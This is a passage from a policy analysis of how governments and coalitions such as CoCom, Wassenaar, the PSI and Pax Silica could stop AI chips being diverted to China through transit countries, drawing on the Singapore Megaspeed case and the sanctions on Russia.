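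Ministers have defended this position consistently. In *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore’s approach to export controls* (2025), a trade minister told parliament that Singapore had no legal obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral controls, though Singapore Customs would help foreign investigators where the law permitted. The same day, the foreign minister argued that any of the world's roughly 200 countries could issue unilateral controls, and that a small trading state should enforce the ones agreed multilaterally. In *Investigating breaches of other countries’ export controls* (2026), the Ministry of Home Affairs said it would investigate and take enforcement action only over breaches of Singapore's own laws.

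Singapore's government expects companies to take foreign export controls into account. An official advisory quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Singapore warns companies* (2025) said the government "does not condone" businesses using their association with Singapore to evade those controls. But ignoring that advice is not in itself an offence.

The foreign minister's argument is a good reason not to enforce every foreign rule automatically. China has also given itself the power to control foreign-made goods that use its technology, so a port that promised to apply every country's rules could face contradictory requirements. The argument is a weaker reason for leaving the chips off Singapore's own list. Singapore could decide that they are sensitive, apply the same rule to all its trading partners and enforce it as domestic law. This would probably not need a new statute, because the list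 is an order under the Act. The drawbacks would be commercial and diplomatic, since Beijing would see that the rule affected China.

### Hong Kong, the United Arab Emirates and Thailand

Hong Kong has stronger powers on paper than its place in smuggling routes might suggest. It requires licences to import, export or transship strategic goods. But its controls follow the multilateral lists, and its government says it implements United Nations sanctions, not those of individual countries. BIS has treated Hong Kong as part of China for licensing since December 2020. An enforcement coalition would have to stop most chips before they reached Hong Kong.

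A 2021 law in the United Arab Emirates covers the re-export, transit and brokering of goods that could contribute to the spread of weapons. In May 2025 the country also promised Washington that it would align its rules more closely with American ones, including protections against the diversion of American technology. That promise may matter more than the law, because the country wants very large numbers of American chips.

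Thailand's 2019 law on trade in WMD-related items also covers transit, transshipment and brokering. Like Malaysia's catch-all control, it is weak against sales of servers to Chinese internet companies, because such sales are not obviously related to weapons. In May 2026 American authorities publicly linked a Bangkok company to the alleged diversion of servers worth billions of dollars to Chinese companies including Alibaba, according to *The US-China AI Chip War*, published by the Singapore-based commentary site Fulcrum. Fulcrum judged Thailand more exposed than its neighbours because the company had ties to the country's national AI programme.

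The table compares the main legal powers. A dash marks a point that CSIS did not compare or that is unclear. The table has no column for punishing breaches of another country's rules because none of these governments appears to do so directly.

| Government | Own controls on AI chips | Catch-all trigger | Transit and brokering | Services and remote access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, Germany | Possible under EU Article 9 | WMD, some military uses, cyber-surveillance | – | WMD and some military uses |
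| Japan | Possible | WMD, conventional weapons | – | WMD |
| South Korea | Possible since 2024, if a group of countries agrees | WMD | – | WMD |
| Taiwan | Possible | WMD | – | No services control |
| Malaysia | Listing under review | WMD, with a chip directive since 2025 | Both | Data centres need not name users |
| Singapore | Follows multilateral lists | WMD | Both | – |
| Hong Kong | Follows multilateral lists | WMD | Transshipment | WMD |
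| United Arab Emirates | – | WMD | Both | – |
| Thailand | – | WMD | Both | – |

### Servers without an offence

Singapore's investigation of Megaspeed, the cloud company that denies smuggling, shows how these gaps affect a case. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), police and customs began looking into Megaspeed and several other companies in February 2025. They established that companies under investigation had bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia. The police wanted to know whether anyone had then sent the servers on to another country.

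Sending the servers on would not necessarily have broken Singapore's law. The suspected offences were false declarations about the purchase of the servers and related matters, so the police had to show that the companies' declarations in Singapore were untrue. Most of the evidence was abroad, in the supplier's records and wherever the servers had ended up. The ministry said that Super Micro, the American supplier, had given limited cooperation, and that repeated requests to American authorities since July 2025 had produced little help with the company.

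In February 2026 the police concluded that they had insufficient evidence of a declaration offence by Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive. They gave her a stern warning for providing information she knew was inaccurate, returned her passport and barred her from re-entering the country. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues, but none of the six has been in Singapore since it began. In other server cases, prosecutors have charged four people and four companies with offences including fraud.

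A law based on false declarations does not cover a dealer who truthfully tells Singapore Customs that a crate of servers is going to an internet company in Shenzhen. If the servers do not meet a specification on Singapore's list, and nobody has reason to suspect a link to WMD, officers may have no offence to charge. A dealer who falsely writes "Malaysia" on the same form risks prison. In practice smugglers usually lie, because the truth could alert the manufacturer or BIS, and the lie lets prosecutors bring a case that they could not bring under the export control law.

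A permit requirement would have helped the police, though perhaps less than it seems. Moving the servers without a permit would have been an offence committed entirely in Singapore, which prosecutors could have proved with local records. But if the companies had obtained a permit by naming a false customer in Malaysia, the police would have needed much the same foreign evidence as before.

Malaysia has a similar problem with older shipments. In November 2026 it began to review past chip shipments to find out whether traders had re-exported any and had complied with local law, as Alhadjri and Zain (2026) reported in *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*. The permit did not exist before 14 July 2025, so for any servers that left earlier, investigators will probably have to look for false customs declarations, as investigators in Singapore did.

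### When the law is not the main obstacle

Events in Malaysia that month are a small test of CSIS's claim. On 10 November the trade minister said that Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, was not under investigation, because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority". Three days later his ministry said that it was checking with customs whether chips imported by the two companies had left the country. Malaysian law had not changed in between, but Singapore had published its account of the case, Washington was expected to tighten its controls, and Teoh reported that banks had halted about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres. Political and commercial pressure seems to have prompted the check.

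Singapore's public statements have also changed more than its law. Wong (2026), in *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*, reported on 24 November that the prime minister had described Singapore as working with the United States on enforcing chip controls. Twelve days earlier, the Ministry of Home Affairs had repeated that Singapore did not enforce other countries' unilateral controls. The two statements are compatible if Singapore shares information and prosecutes fraud, but neither adds to the offences its officers can enforce.

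CSIS's claim therefore seems right about lists of goods in the transit countries too. Malaysia introduced its permit requirement in a day, and Singapore could probably list the chips if it chose to. The missing offence is a legal problem for airport officers, but its absence is mostly the cabinet's choice. The claim is less convincing for remote access, where a catch-all control aimed at weapons gives regulators little authority and a government might well need new legislation.

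Fulcrum argues that the main constraint for many Southeast Asian governments is capacity, not political will. Its best evidence is that Chinese companies often hold their foreign subsidiaries through layers of firms in places such as the British Virgin Islands and the Cayman Islands, and reorganise them frequently. Even if Malaysia required every data centre to name its customers, a regulator would still have to work out who owned those customers.

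## Choosing the form: treaty-like regime, small group or bilateral deals

Governments that want to act together against diversion have to make four choices. They can admit many countries or few. They can decide by consensus or by majority, or leave each member to decide for itself. Their promises can be legally binding or voluntary. And they can share only a list of controlled goods, which each country enforces as it sees fit, or share the enforcement too, by holding shipments and handing over evidence at one another's request.

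The widest and most binding form already exists for weapons of mass destruction. Resolution 1540, which the UN Security Council adopted in 2004, obliges every state to control the export, transit, transshipment and re-export of items related to such weapons. This helps to explain why the laws of Malaysia, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates cover transit but apply to little beyond those items. A similar resolution on AI chips is not feasible, because China has a veto in the Council. An export control group that decides by majority vote is almost as unlikely, since none of the main groups, past or present, has let members outvote a government on what its companies may sell.

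### CoCom's veto on exports

The United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, in 1949 to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc and later China. By its last years it had 17 members: Australia, Japan and every NATO country except Iceland. It was the strictest arrangement of its kind, yet it had no treaty. Delegates met in Paris under an informal agreement, and each government put their decisions into its own law.

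The members of CoCom, the Cold War export-control committee, kept lists of arms, nuclear items and dual-use goods, and changed them only by unanimous agreement, which made it hard to add an item. A member that wanted to sell one of the more sensitive items to a Soviet buyer had to ask the others, and any of them could refuse. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States used this veto to block almost all such requests for most of the 1980s.

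CoCom's controls held only as long as its members accepted them. In the 1950s CoCom restricted the export of more goods to China than to the Soviet Union. Britain announced in 1957 that it would no longer apply the extra restrictions, most other members followed, and the United States could not make them restore them.

CoCom also had no inspectors, so it depended on each member to catch its own exporters. Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union large milling machines that could shape submarine propellers precisely enough to make them quieter. Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry that the machines were a simpler model that CoCom did not restrict. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, supplied the computer controls. Neither government detected the violation. An employee of a trading company involved in the deal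 wrote to CoCom in late 1985, but the Japanese ministry at first accepted Toshiba Machine's denial. The police acted in 1987, after months of American pressure.

A Japanese court gave two managers suspended sentences and fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, about $16,000 at the time. The US reaction was much harsher. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and a 1988 law imposed two three-year bans, one on imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm and the other on US government contracts with both parent companies. Japan raised the maximum prison term for illegal exports from three years to five and hired more inspectors.

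Analysts still dispute how much the machines helped, since some Soviet submarines had become quieter before the machines arrived. Toshiba Machine gave a false description on an official form, as today's chip smugglers do, and CoCom's common list and veto did nothing to detect it. Japan finally acted because of a threat, made outside CoCom's rules, to its companies' business in the United States.

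A CoCom-style veto on chip sales would be much harder to agree on now. CoCom's members traded little with the Soviet Union and relied on the United States for their defence, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Japan, South Korea and Australia. The United States would also have to accept that other members could block its own sales. It has been willing to license H200 sales to China since January 2026, and Japan or the Netherlands could have vetoed them under CoCom's rules.

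### Agreements with countries outside CoCom

CoCom faced the transit problem in neutral countries. In November 1983, customs officers in Hamburg and in Sweden, which was not a CoCom member, seized containers with parts of a powerful American VAX computer. The computer had travelled through South Africa and was bound for the Soviet Union.

In 1985 Congress amended section 5(k) of the Export Administration Act so that American negotiators could offer to treat countries outside CoCom like members for licensing if those countries adopted comparable controls. Austria, Finland, Sweden, Switzerland and eventually Hong Kong qualified. Their companies got American technology with less delay and paperwork, and their governments did not have to join an openly anti-Soviet body.

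Much of the practical work was done by a document called an import certificate. Suppose a distributor in one of these countries wanted an American computer:

1. The distributor asked its own government for a certificate, and promised in return not to re-export the computer without that government's permission.
2. The American exporter filed the certificate with its licence application.
3. After delivery, customs officers in the importing country could confirm that the computer had arrived.

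If the distributor then sent the computer to Moscow, it broke a promise to its own government, which could punish it under local law. Singapore's police had no such offence to charge in the Megaspeed investigation. An import certificate system in Singapore and Malaysia would have given each government a record of imports and a promise from the importer that it could enforce. It would not have helped with remote access, because using a server remotely does not break a promise not to re-export it.

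There is little public evidence of how much diversion these agreements prevented. They also lacked a good way to end a partner's status when circumstances changed. Hong Kong returned to Chinese rule in 1997 but kept its preferential licensing until Washington withdrew it in 2020.

### Why Wassenaar sets lists and does not police them

CoCom closed in March 1994, and 33 countries set up the Wassenaar Arrangement in its place in 1996. Russia and several of its former allies were founding members. Wassenaar now has 42 members, who agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods by consensus. Its founding document makes decisions on transfers "the sole responsibility of each Participating State".

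Wassenaar members notify one another when they refuse certain dual-use exports. For the more sensitive items, they also report approving a sale that another member refused in the previous three years. They cannot block one another's exports, as a single government could under CoCom, but any member can block a new rule.

Consensus among 42 governments would be difficult even without a determined opponent. If each government had an independent 95 percent chance of accepting a proposal, all 42 would accept it about 12 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for a group of ten. Real objections are not independent, however, and one member, Russia, has been the main obstacle since 2022. A smaller group helps mostly because it can leave out the likely objector.

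The Wassenaar Arrangement's founders wanted governments to be open with one another about sales, and gave its small secretariat in Vienna no power to inspect or investigate. Members could not easily add enforcement now, because they would have to share information about smuggling routes with Russia, a member that has itself been buying diverted technology. Most of the places that matter for chip diversion, including Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates, are not members.

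The Wassenaar lists still matter in Singapore and Hong Kong, which copy them into their own law. A new entry for AI chips would therefore create the offence that Singapore's customs officers now lack, and no minister would have to defend an American rule. Russia's position makes such an entry very unlikely.

### Interdiction without a treaty

The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) has no control list of its own and concentrates on stopping shipments. In December 2002 Spanish forces, acting on American information, boarded the *So San*, a ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen. The United States let it sail on because it found no clear legal ground to seize the cargo. President George W. Bush announced the PSI five months later.

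Eleven governments published a Statement of Interdiction Principles in September 2003, and more than 100 have since endorsed it, including Singapore and Malaysia. It is voluntary and creates no new legal powers, but it lists specific actions against shipments related to weapons of mass destruction. Governments that endorse it undertake to search suspect ships in their own ports, seriously consider letting other countries board ships that fly their flag, deny suspect aircraft the use of their airspace, and inspect suspect cargo when their ports or airfields serve as transshipment points.

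The best-known success credited to the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) is the interception of the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship. In October 2003 its owner diverted it to Italy at the German government's request, and inspectors there found centrifuge parts made by a Malaysian company and bound for Libya. American officials credited the PSI, though others said the operation was already under way without it. Governments have published few other cases, so the PSI's record is hard to judge.

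The United States added binding ship-boarding agreements with 11 flag states, including Liberia and Panama, where it needed quick answers. When American officers ask to board a Panamanian ship in international waters that they suspect of carrying WMD-related cargo, Panama has two hours to respond. If it doesn't, the officers may treat its silence as consent.

AI chips are outside the PSI's scope, and smugglers usually send them by air, so boarding ships would seldom help. The PSI's method would carry over to a chip coalition better than its legal text. The coalition could name a contact in each customs service, set a deadline for answering requests to hold a crate, and practise with test cases. None of this needs a treaty, but each customs service would need authority under its own law to hold the crate.

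### What Pax Silica commits its members to

Pax Silica is now the closest thing to an enforcement coalition for AI chips, though the State Department started it to secure the supply of everything AI depends on, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Seven countries signed its declaration at the launch in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, counted 25 signatories by August 2026 (*Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, 2026). A separate statement on access to AI had 35 signatories.

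Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined Pax Silica in January 2026, and India joined in February. The European Union signed in June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). The Netherlands also joined that month, which Martindale considered important because ASML is a bottleneck in chipmaking (*US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance*, 2026). Membership counts vary depending on whether they include partners that take part without signing, such as Taiwan.

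The *Pax Silica Declaration* is short and almost entirely about investment and supply. Its signatories "encourage", "support" and "seek", and "intend" to strengthen cooperation. It does not mention export controls or diversion; the closest it comes is one sentence supporting "cooperation on the enforcement of our respective policies" to keep sensitive technologies out of the wrong hands.

Because of the word "respective", a government such as Singapore's, whose policy is not to enforce other countries' unilateral controls, can sign that sentence without changing what it does.

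CEPA, another Washington think tank, criticised Pax Silica early on for its unclear membership criteria and vague commitments to action. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean lists similar complaints, that the initiative is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and sees few tangible results so far. He still thinks it is the best-placed small-group initiative for keeping the United States ahead in technology. That is a reasonable defence of Pax Silica as a group for promoting investment, but it doesn't address whether the members would stop a shipment.

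There is also some doubt about whether Washington set up the group to restrain China. *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, argues that the United States now prioritizes its own lead and market growth over slowing its competitors, and cites the decision to allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers. If that is right, partners may hesitate to spend money and lose goodwill policing chips that Washington might license for sale the following year.

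### What the San Francisco Declaration adds

Ten members signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, on 15 November 2026. The signatories were all seven founders of Pax Silica, plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, according to both the State Department release reported in Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) and Combs's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026).

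This text comes closer to addressing diversion. The sensitive technologies that its signatories want to protect can be goods, software, knowledge or components. They include technologies whose theft, "illicit transfer" or acquisition by hostile actors could bring military or intelligence advantages or create economic leverage. The State Department did not choose the word "diversion", but smuggling an Nvidia server would be an illicit transfer on any ordinary reading. Renting the same server to a Chinese company might not be, where no law forbids it. The declaration also covers critical infrastructure, such as ports and logistics systems, but there it addresses disruption or hostile control rather than the goods passing through.

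The declaration's signatories call for stronger enforcement of national policies and propose five working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply-chain cooperation, secure industrial hubs, and security and resilience. None is specifically about export enforcement, although the security and resilience group could take it up. The State Department said the declaration gave the coalition "a common baseline and a path to act on it".

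The San Francisco Declaration does not commit its signatories to any enforcement, such as listing AI chips, inspecting suspect shipments, answering requests for records or prosecuting offenders. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) describes it as political cooperation without treaty-like legal obligations, and notes that specific measures depend on later decisions.

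The main weakness of the San Francisco Declaration is that it is hard to think of anything a customs service could do, or fail to do, that would clearly break it. Being voluntary matters less, since CoCom had no treaty and the PSI is voluntary too. A government that had endorsed the PSI's principles and then ignored a suspect shipment in its port would still plainly have fallen short of them. The working groups could fix the Declaration's weakness with a single page of operational commitments, for instance that each customs service will hold a shipment for 72 hours when another member gives specific grounds for suspicion.

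The membership is also odd for an enforcement group. Singapore, India and the United Arab Emirates are useful members because traders move or resell chips through all three. But Taiwan, where TSMC makes the processors, did not sign, nor did the Netherlands or any other EU country.

Signing the Pax Silica declaration did not bring easier access to chips either. Four days after Singapore signed, the November 2026 rule took effect and required licences for chip shipments there. Under section 5(k), a country that adopted stricter controls could expect lighter American licensing in return. Pax Silica has no such exchange so far, so a transit country has less reason to follow a general declaration with inspections.

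### The fund and the Panama project

The State Department said in March 2026 that it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and semiconductor supply chains, and that it hoped to attract private and sovereign wealth investors. The fund's stated purposes do not include enforcement. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of the money Congress had appropriated or the department had spent.

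The smaller sum is more relevant. The department invited bids for a cargo-verification system that would start in Panama and might later spread along what it calls a "Silicon Highway". The funding notice, the U.S. Department of State's *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project* (2026), set a closing date of 20 August 2026. The $50 million ceiling covers both the Panama pilot and any expansion. The U.S. Department of State's *Questions and Answers* (2026) told bidders to plan for further Pax Silica signatories from the start. Bean adds that the second phase would include India, several Latin American countries and some countries outside the group, such as Indonesia.

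The system would combine cargo manifests, customs declarations and shipping records, protect them with cryptography, and use AI to estimate which shipments are risky. Cargo that passed would clear customs faster. As of 17 November, Bureaucracy Times had found no confirmed winner, funding obligation or start of operations. It also noted that the public listing gave the programme's total funding as $0, though that may be a clerical matter.

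Bean thinks such tracking could help enforce controls on AI chips, and it could, within limits. Cryptography can prove who made a declaration and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the declaration was true. If a trader declared a crate of H100s as adapters, the system would securely record the false description. The benefit would come from comparing records, which could show, for example, that a server left Taiwan under one description and reached the next port under another.

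Panama is also a strange place to begin if the aim is to intercept diverted chips. The department probably chose it for the canal. The documented routes to China run mostly through South-East Asia, and many of the servers have travelled by air. A pilot at Kuala Lumpur airport would be a better test, but Malaysia has not joined Pax Silica.

### Bills that would press allies to align

Some members of Congress would rather compel allies than wait for working groups. The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware) would press allied governments to match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment for China, and would extend American rules to their companies if they did not. Its main targets are the Netherlands and Japan. Martindale reported that tension over the bill remained even as the Dutch joined Pax Silica in June 2026.

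H.R. 6058, a House bill, would make the pressure routine. Section 4 would direct the Secretary of State to coordinate with countries with significant semiconductor capabilities, according to a summary by Congress Docket, a site that tracks legislation. The aims include aligning controls on equipment and materials, tightening limits on servicing and technical help, sharing information about end users, and working together on monitoring and enforcement to prevent circumvention.

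If a cooperating country's safeguards proved too weak, the Secretary would have to explain the deficiencies and, within 21 days, ask the Commerce Secretary to convene a review board to plan a response. The Secretary would also recommend stronger use of the foreign direct product rule and new Entity List entries for companies at risk in that country. Congress would receive a report every 90 days.

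Both measures are proposals, and H.R. 6058's duties would begin only on enactment. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then lapses and must be reintroduced.

The bills concentrate on producers, which limits their value against diversion. Aligned controls would stop Chinese factories from replacing American machines with Japanese ones, but they would do much less to stop a shell company in Malaysia from buying finished servers. H.R. 6058 might cover Malaysia, which has a large chip-packaging industry, but it is unclear whether it would cover a country that has only a port, an airport and some data centres. Its provisions on joint enforcement and end-user checks are the most relevant to diversion, and an amendment could extend them to transit countries.

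The evidence on whether threats work is mixed. The sanctions on Toshiba and Kongsberg coincided with real improvements in Japanese and Norwegian enforcement. But in 1982, when President Reagan extended American controls to European companies supplying a Soviet gas pipeline, Britain and France ordered their companies to honour the contracts, and Reagan lifted the measures within five months. Toshiba had broken a rule that its own government accepted, whereas the Europeans had never agreed to restrict the pipeline. This counts against using threats to impose new rules on the Dutch, and in favour of using them, sparingly, when a partner ignores breaches of rules it has already adopted.

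### Small groups and the countries they leave out

The main arguments for a small group are speed and trust. A few governments can update a control list in weeks as chips change, while Wassenaar may need years. They can share intelligence they would not give to all 42 Wassenaar members, and they can leave out a country that would block decisions. The coalition that restricted exports to Russia from 2022 acted without waiting for a universal regime. A small group is especially attractive for AI chips because few countries make them or the machines used to produce them.

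| Arrangement | Members | Who decides | Legal form | What members share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom, 1949–1994 | 17 | All together, on lists and sensitive sales | Informal agreement, applied through national law | Lists and a veto on sales |
| US agreements with non-members, from 1985 | One partner at a time | Washington and the partner | Bilateral understandings and local law | Import certificates and re-export controls |
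| Wassenaar, since 1996 | 42 | All together on lists, each alone on sales | Voluntary | Lists and notices of refusals |
| PSI, since 2003 | More than 100 | Each alone | Voluntary, plus 11 binding boarding agreements | Interdiction and exercises |
| Pax Silica, since 2025 | 25 by August 2026 | Each alone | Political declarations | Proposed working groups and projects |

One objection is that the chips pass through countries outside the group. Of the five countries that BIS named in its November 2026 rule, only Singapore is in Pax Silica. Vietnam, which appears in the shipment records, is also outside it. If smugglers can change routes easily, strict enforcement in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates would mainly shift smuggling to Thailand and Vietnam.

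Even without those countries' cooperation, producers can refuse to sell to a doubtful reseller in Thailand, for example. They can also share the names of buyers they have turned away, so that a shell company rejected by one server maker cannot simply buy from another. But neither measure recovers chips that have already reached smugglers in Thailand.

Widening Pax Silica would help only if new members took on obligations, and some would be wary of joining. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the signatories "an exclusive small circle" and predicted that excluding China would raise their own companies' costs. The choice may be made harder by a draft US letter, described in Stanciuc's *Pax Silica* (2026), which warns the 35 signatories that they cannot also join China's rival AI framework.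 Malaysia might agree to inspect more cargo, but be much less willing if it also had to renounce a Chinese-led organisation.

A mixed design, which would not need a treaty among all the countries involved, therefore looks more promising than any single form. A small group of producers, including Taiwan and the Netherlands, would agree on which items to control and would share information about buyers. Each transit country would sign a bilateral agreement like those under section 5(k), under which it would adopt import certificates and make unauthorised re-export an offence in its own law in exchange for easier licensing. Its customs service could also join a PSI-style network for holding suspect shipments, without the government having to endorse American policy towards China.

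A weakness of bilateral deals is that each country will bargain for weaker terms than its neighbour accepted. If Malaysia agreed to import certificates in 2027 and Vietnam held out until 2029, smugglers could route shipments through Vietnam for those two years. A common minimum standard would reduce that problem, as would a single date after which licensing became easier only for countries that had met the standard.

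## What the controls on Russia show about transit countries

The controls on Russia are the largest recent test of how a small group of countries can enforce export controls through countries outside the group. After Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, its European and Asian allies and a few others banned exports of weapons parts and many other goods to Russia. Russian buyers turned to China, Turkey, Central Asia and the Gulf. Customs offices recorded much of that trade, so economists know more about diversion to Russia than anyone yet knows about the diversion of AI chips.

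### A short list, an envoy and a threat to banks

The coalition has no treaty. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026), a quarterly study from the Kyiv School of Economics, lists twelve members that adopted export controls: the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore. They produce about 60 percent of the world's GDP but have only 15 percent of its people, according to *Why Europe Must Develop Extraterritorial Sanctions* (Hilgenstock, 2025), and none of the ten largest emerging economies is among them. Singapore adopted its controls even though no UN resolution required it to. It refuses to enforce other countries' unilateral controls but will evidently impose its own when it judges the cause serious enough.

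*Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025), a brief from the French research centre CEPII, counts 2,067 products that members restricted. Customs services in transit countries were not going to police all of these on other countries' behalf, so the EU, the US, the UK and Japan agreed on a much shorter common high-priority list. It has 50 entries, few enough for a customs officer in Almaty or a bank clerk in Istanbul to check an invoice against them. Each entry is a six-digit customs code, the most detailed level that countries share. The European Commission's *List of common high priority items* (2024) describes the items as found in Russian weapons in Ukraine or critical to making such weapons. Integrated circuits are in the top tier, and lower tiers include radio equipment, bearings and computer-controlled machine tools.

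In June 2023 BIS set up an enforcement partnership with its counterparts in the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. According to Export Compliance Daily's *US, Allies Launch Export Enforcement Coordination Effort, Hoping for More Penalties*, the five agreed to exchange information on violations and smuggling methods, and BIS expected joint investigations to follow. The five countries already shared intelligence, and none was a major transit country. BIS's head of enforcement wanted to add European and Asian partners later. None of the trade studies isolates the partnership's effect.

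The EU appointed David O'Sullivan as its sanctions envoy in December 2022, and he was largely responsible for persuading the transit countries. He told The Kyiv Independent that he spent much of his time in Central Asia, the Caucasus, Turkey, Serbia, the UAE and South-East Asia, sometimes travelling with American and British officials. In Kazakhstan he concentrated on the 50 listed items, and The Astana Times' *EU Sanctions Envoy Commends Cooperation with Kazakhstan* quotes him praising "very useful cooperation" on them.

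The United States added a threat to foreign banks on 22 December 2023 with Executive Order 14114, which lets the Treasury punish those that handle significant transactions for Russia's military industry (Morrison Foerster, *U.S. Authorizes Secondary Sanctions on Banks Supporting Russia’s Military-Industrial Base*). These measures are called secondary sanctions because they punish a third party for dealing with the target. A Turkish bank may never handle an American product, but it needs access to dollars, which the Treasury can cut off. The deputy Treasury secretary, Wally Adeyemo, recalled in ThePrint that large banks "from their CEOs on down" soon asked for meetings about how to keep that access.

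The EU, which officially regards secondary sanctions as unlawful, has adopted milder powers. Since 2023 it has been able to blacklist companies in third countries and to ban exports of particular goods to an entire country that smugglers persistently use. In July 2025 it added a power to cut off foreign banks. In November 2025 Hilgenstock noted that the EU had never used the country-wide ban. When O'Sullivan visited Kyrgyzstan in February 2026, about 80 goods were under scrutiny, RFE/RL reported. The EU imposed anti-circumvention measures on the country in April, according to bne IntelliNews' *New report documents how Central Asian states abet Russian sanctions-busting*.

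### How much less Russia imported

Russia stopped publishing detailed trade statistics in 2022, so most researchers add up the sales to Russia that other countries report. Using these reports, Risinger and Hilgenstock find that Russia's imports of the 50 listed goods fell by more than half in value and have not recovered, although its arms factories needed more of them than before. Direct sales from the coalition almost disappeared. Ito (2026), in *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia*, compared restricted with unrestricted goods, and Russia with other destinations, from 2019 to 2024. He estimates that the embargo cut the EU's exports of high-priority goods to Russia by 93 percent.

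Emlinger and Lefebvre reach a much gloomier conclusion. They checked product by product and found that, for 73 percent of the high-priority products, countries outside the coalition had completely made up for what its members stopped selling to Russia between 2021 and 2023.

Some of the disagreement comes from the data. Sellers' reports miss part of the trade, especially from China and Hong Kong, so the true fall may have been smaller than the reported one. On the other hand, the French calculation weights minor and major products equally, and spending can recover even when supply does not. One of its examples of full replacement, tapered roller bearings, is charted in dollars, and Bank of Finland researchers found that the price of those bearings from China nearly quadrupled (reported in Ma, 2025, *Despite their ‘no limits’ friendship, Russia is paying a nearly 90% markup*).

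The results also vary widely by type of good. Before the war Russia bought most of its top-tier chips from the Netherlands, about $20 million a month in 2021. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026), the first edition of the Kyiv study, finds that Hong Kong became the main supplier, but its sales hardly made up for the lost Dutch sales alone. For bearings and optical parts Russia found new sellers in Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand, and probably lost little. It now imports more machine tools and components for them than before the invasion, mostly from China. The controls therefore worked best on goods that few countries make.

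### New suppliers and new routes

Not all of this trade is diversion. Hilgenstock used individual Russian customs records, which were still fairly complete for 2023, to divide that year's high-priority imports by origin:

- Chinese producers' own substitutes made up about 60 percent.
- Goods that coalition companies had made in third countries made up 25 percent.
- Goods made in coalition countries and resold through places such as China, Turkey and the UAE made up 14 percent.

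Only the last of these groups crossed a coalition border, so better inspections at coalition ports could have affected at most about a seventh of the trade. Stopping goods made in third countries requires either a rule that applies abroad or help from the country where they are made. AI servers assembled in Malaysia raise the same problem.

The most careful work on routes concerns Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, which share a customs union with Russia. In *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions*, Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2024) used monthly data on exports from the EU and the UK between 2017 and 2023. They made three comparisons at once: before and after the sanctions, these three countries against the rest of the world, and sanctioned against other goods. These comparisons rule out most innocent explanations, such as a general economic boom in Kazakhstan.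 Exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries rose by an extra 25 to 45 percent compared with other goods, and the new routes appeared within months.

Many of the goods exported to the three countries never arrived. Suppose a lorry carrying electronics from Germany to Kyrgyzstan travels through Russia and unloads in Moscow. Germany records an export to Kyrgyzstan, but Kyrgyzstan records no import. Before 2022, the exporters' and importers' figures roughly matched. Afterwards, exporters recorded over $2 billion more in goods a year than the three countries did, a gap equal to about half of the abnormal rise in exports to them. The same kind of comparison exposed the gap in Malaysian server trade.

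In February 2023 the EU banned the transit of dual-use goods through Russia. The missing trade in those goods then declined somewhat compared with other goods, but it did not stop.

The extra exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries replaced only about 10 percent of the direct trade that Russia had lost, although these routes received a lot of press attention. The share was much higher for hundreds of individual products. Ito likewise finds limited evidence of EU goods reaching Russia through friendly countries, and much stronger evidence that China, India and Turkey sold Russia more of their own goods. By his count, increased exports from friendly countries offset half of the EU's lost sales of restricted goods in 2022 and almost all of them in 2023, again measured in dollars.

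Corsetti, Demir and Javorcik (2026), in *Trading around Geopolitics*, studied who took up this business, using customs records for individual Turkish firms from 2021 to 2023 and excluding re-exports. Turkish exports to Russia rose by about a third relative to exports elsewhere, and more than 8,000 firms started selling there. Turkish subsidiaries of Western companies held back, even on goods that no government had restricted. The estimates for American-owned subsidiaries imply a fall of roughly 70 percent, though there were few such subsidiaries. Turkish law was the same for all these firms, so the difference probably reflects how much business each could lose in the West.

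### What Russia paid

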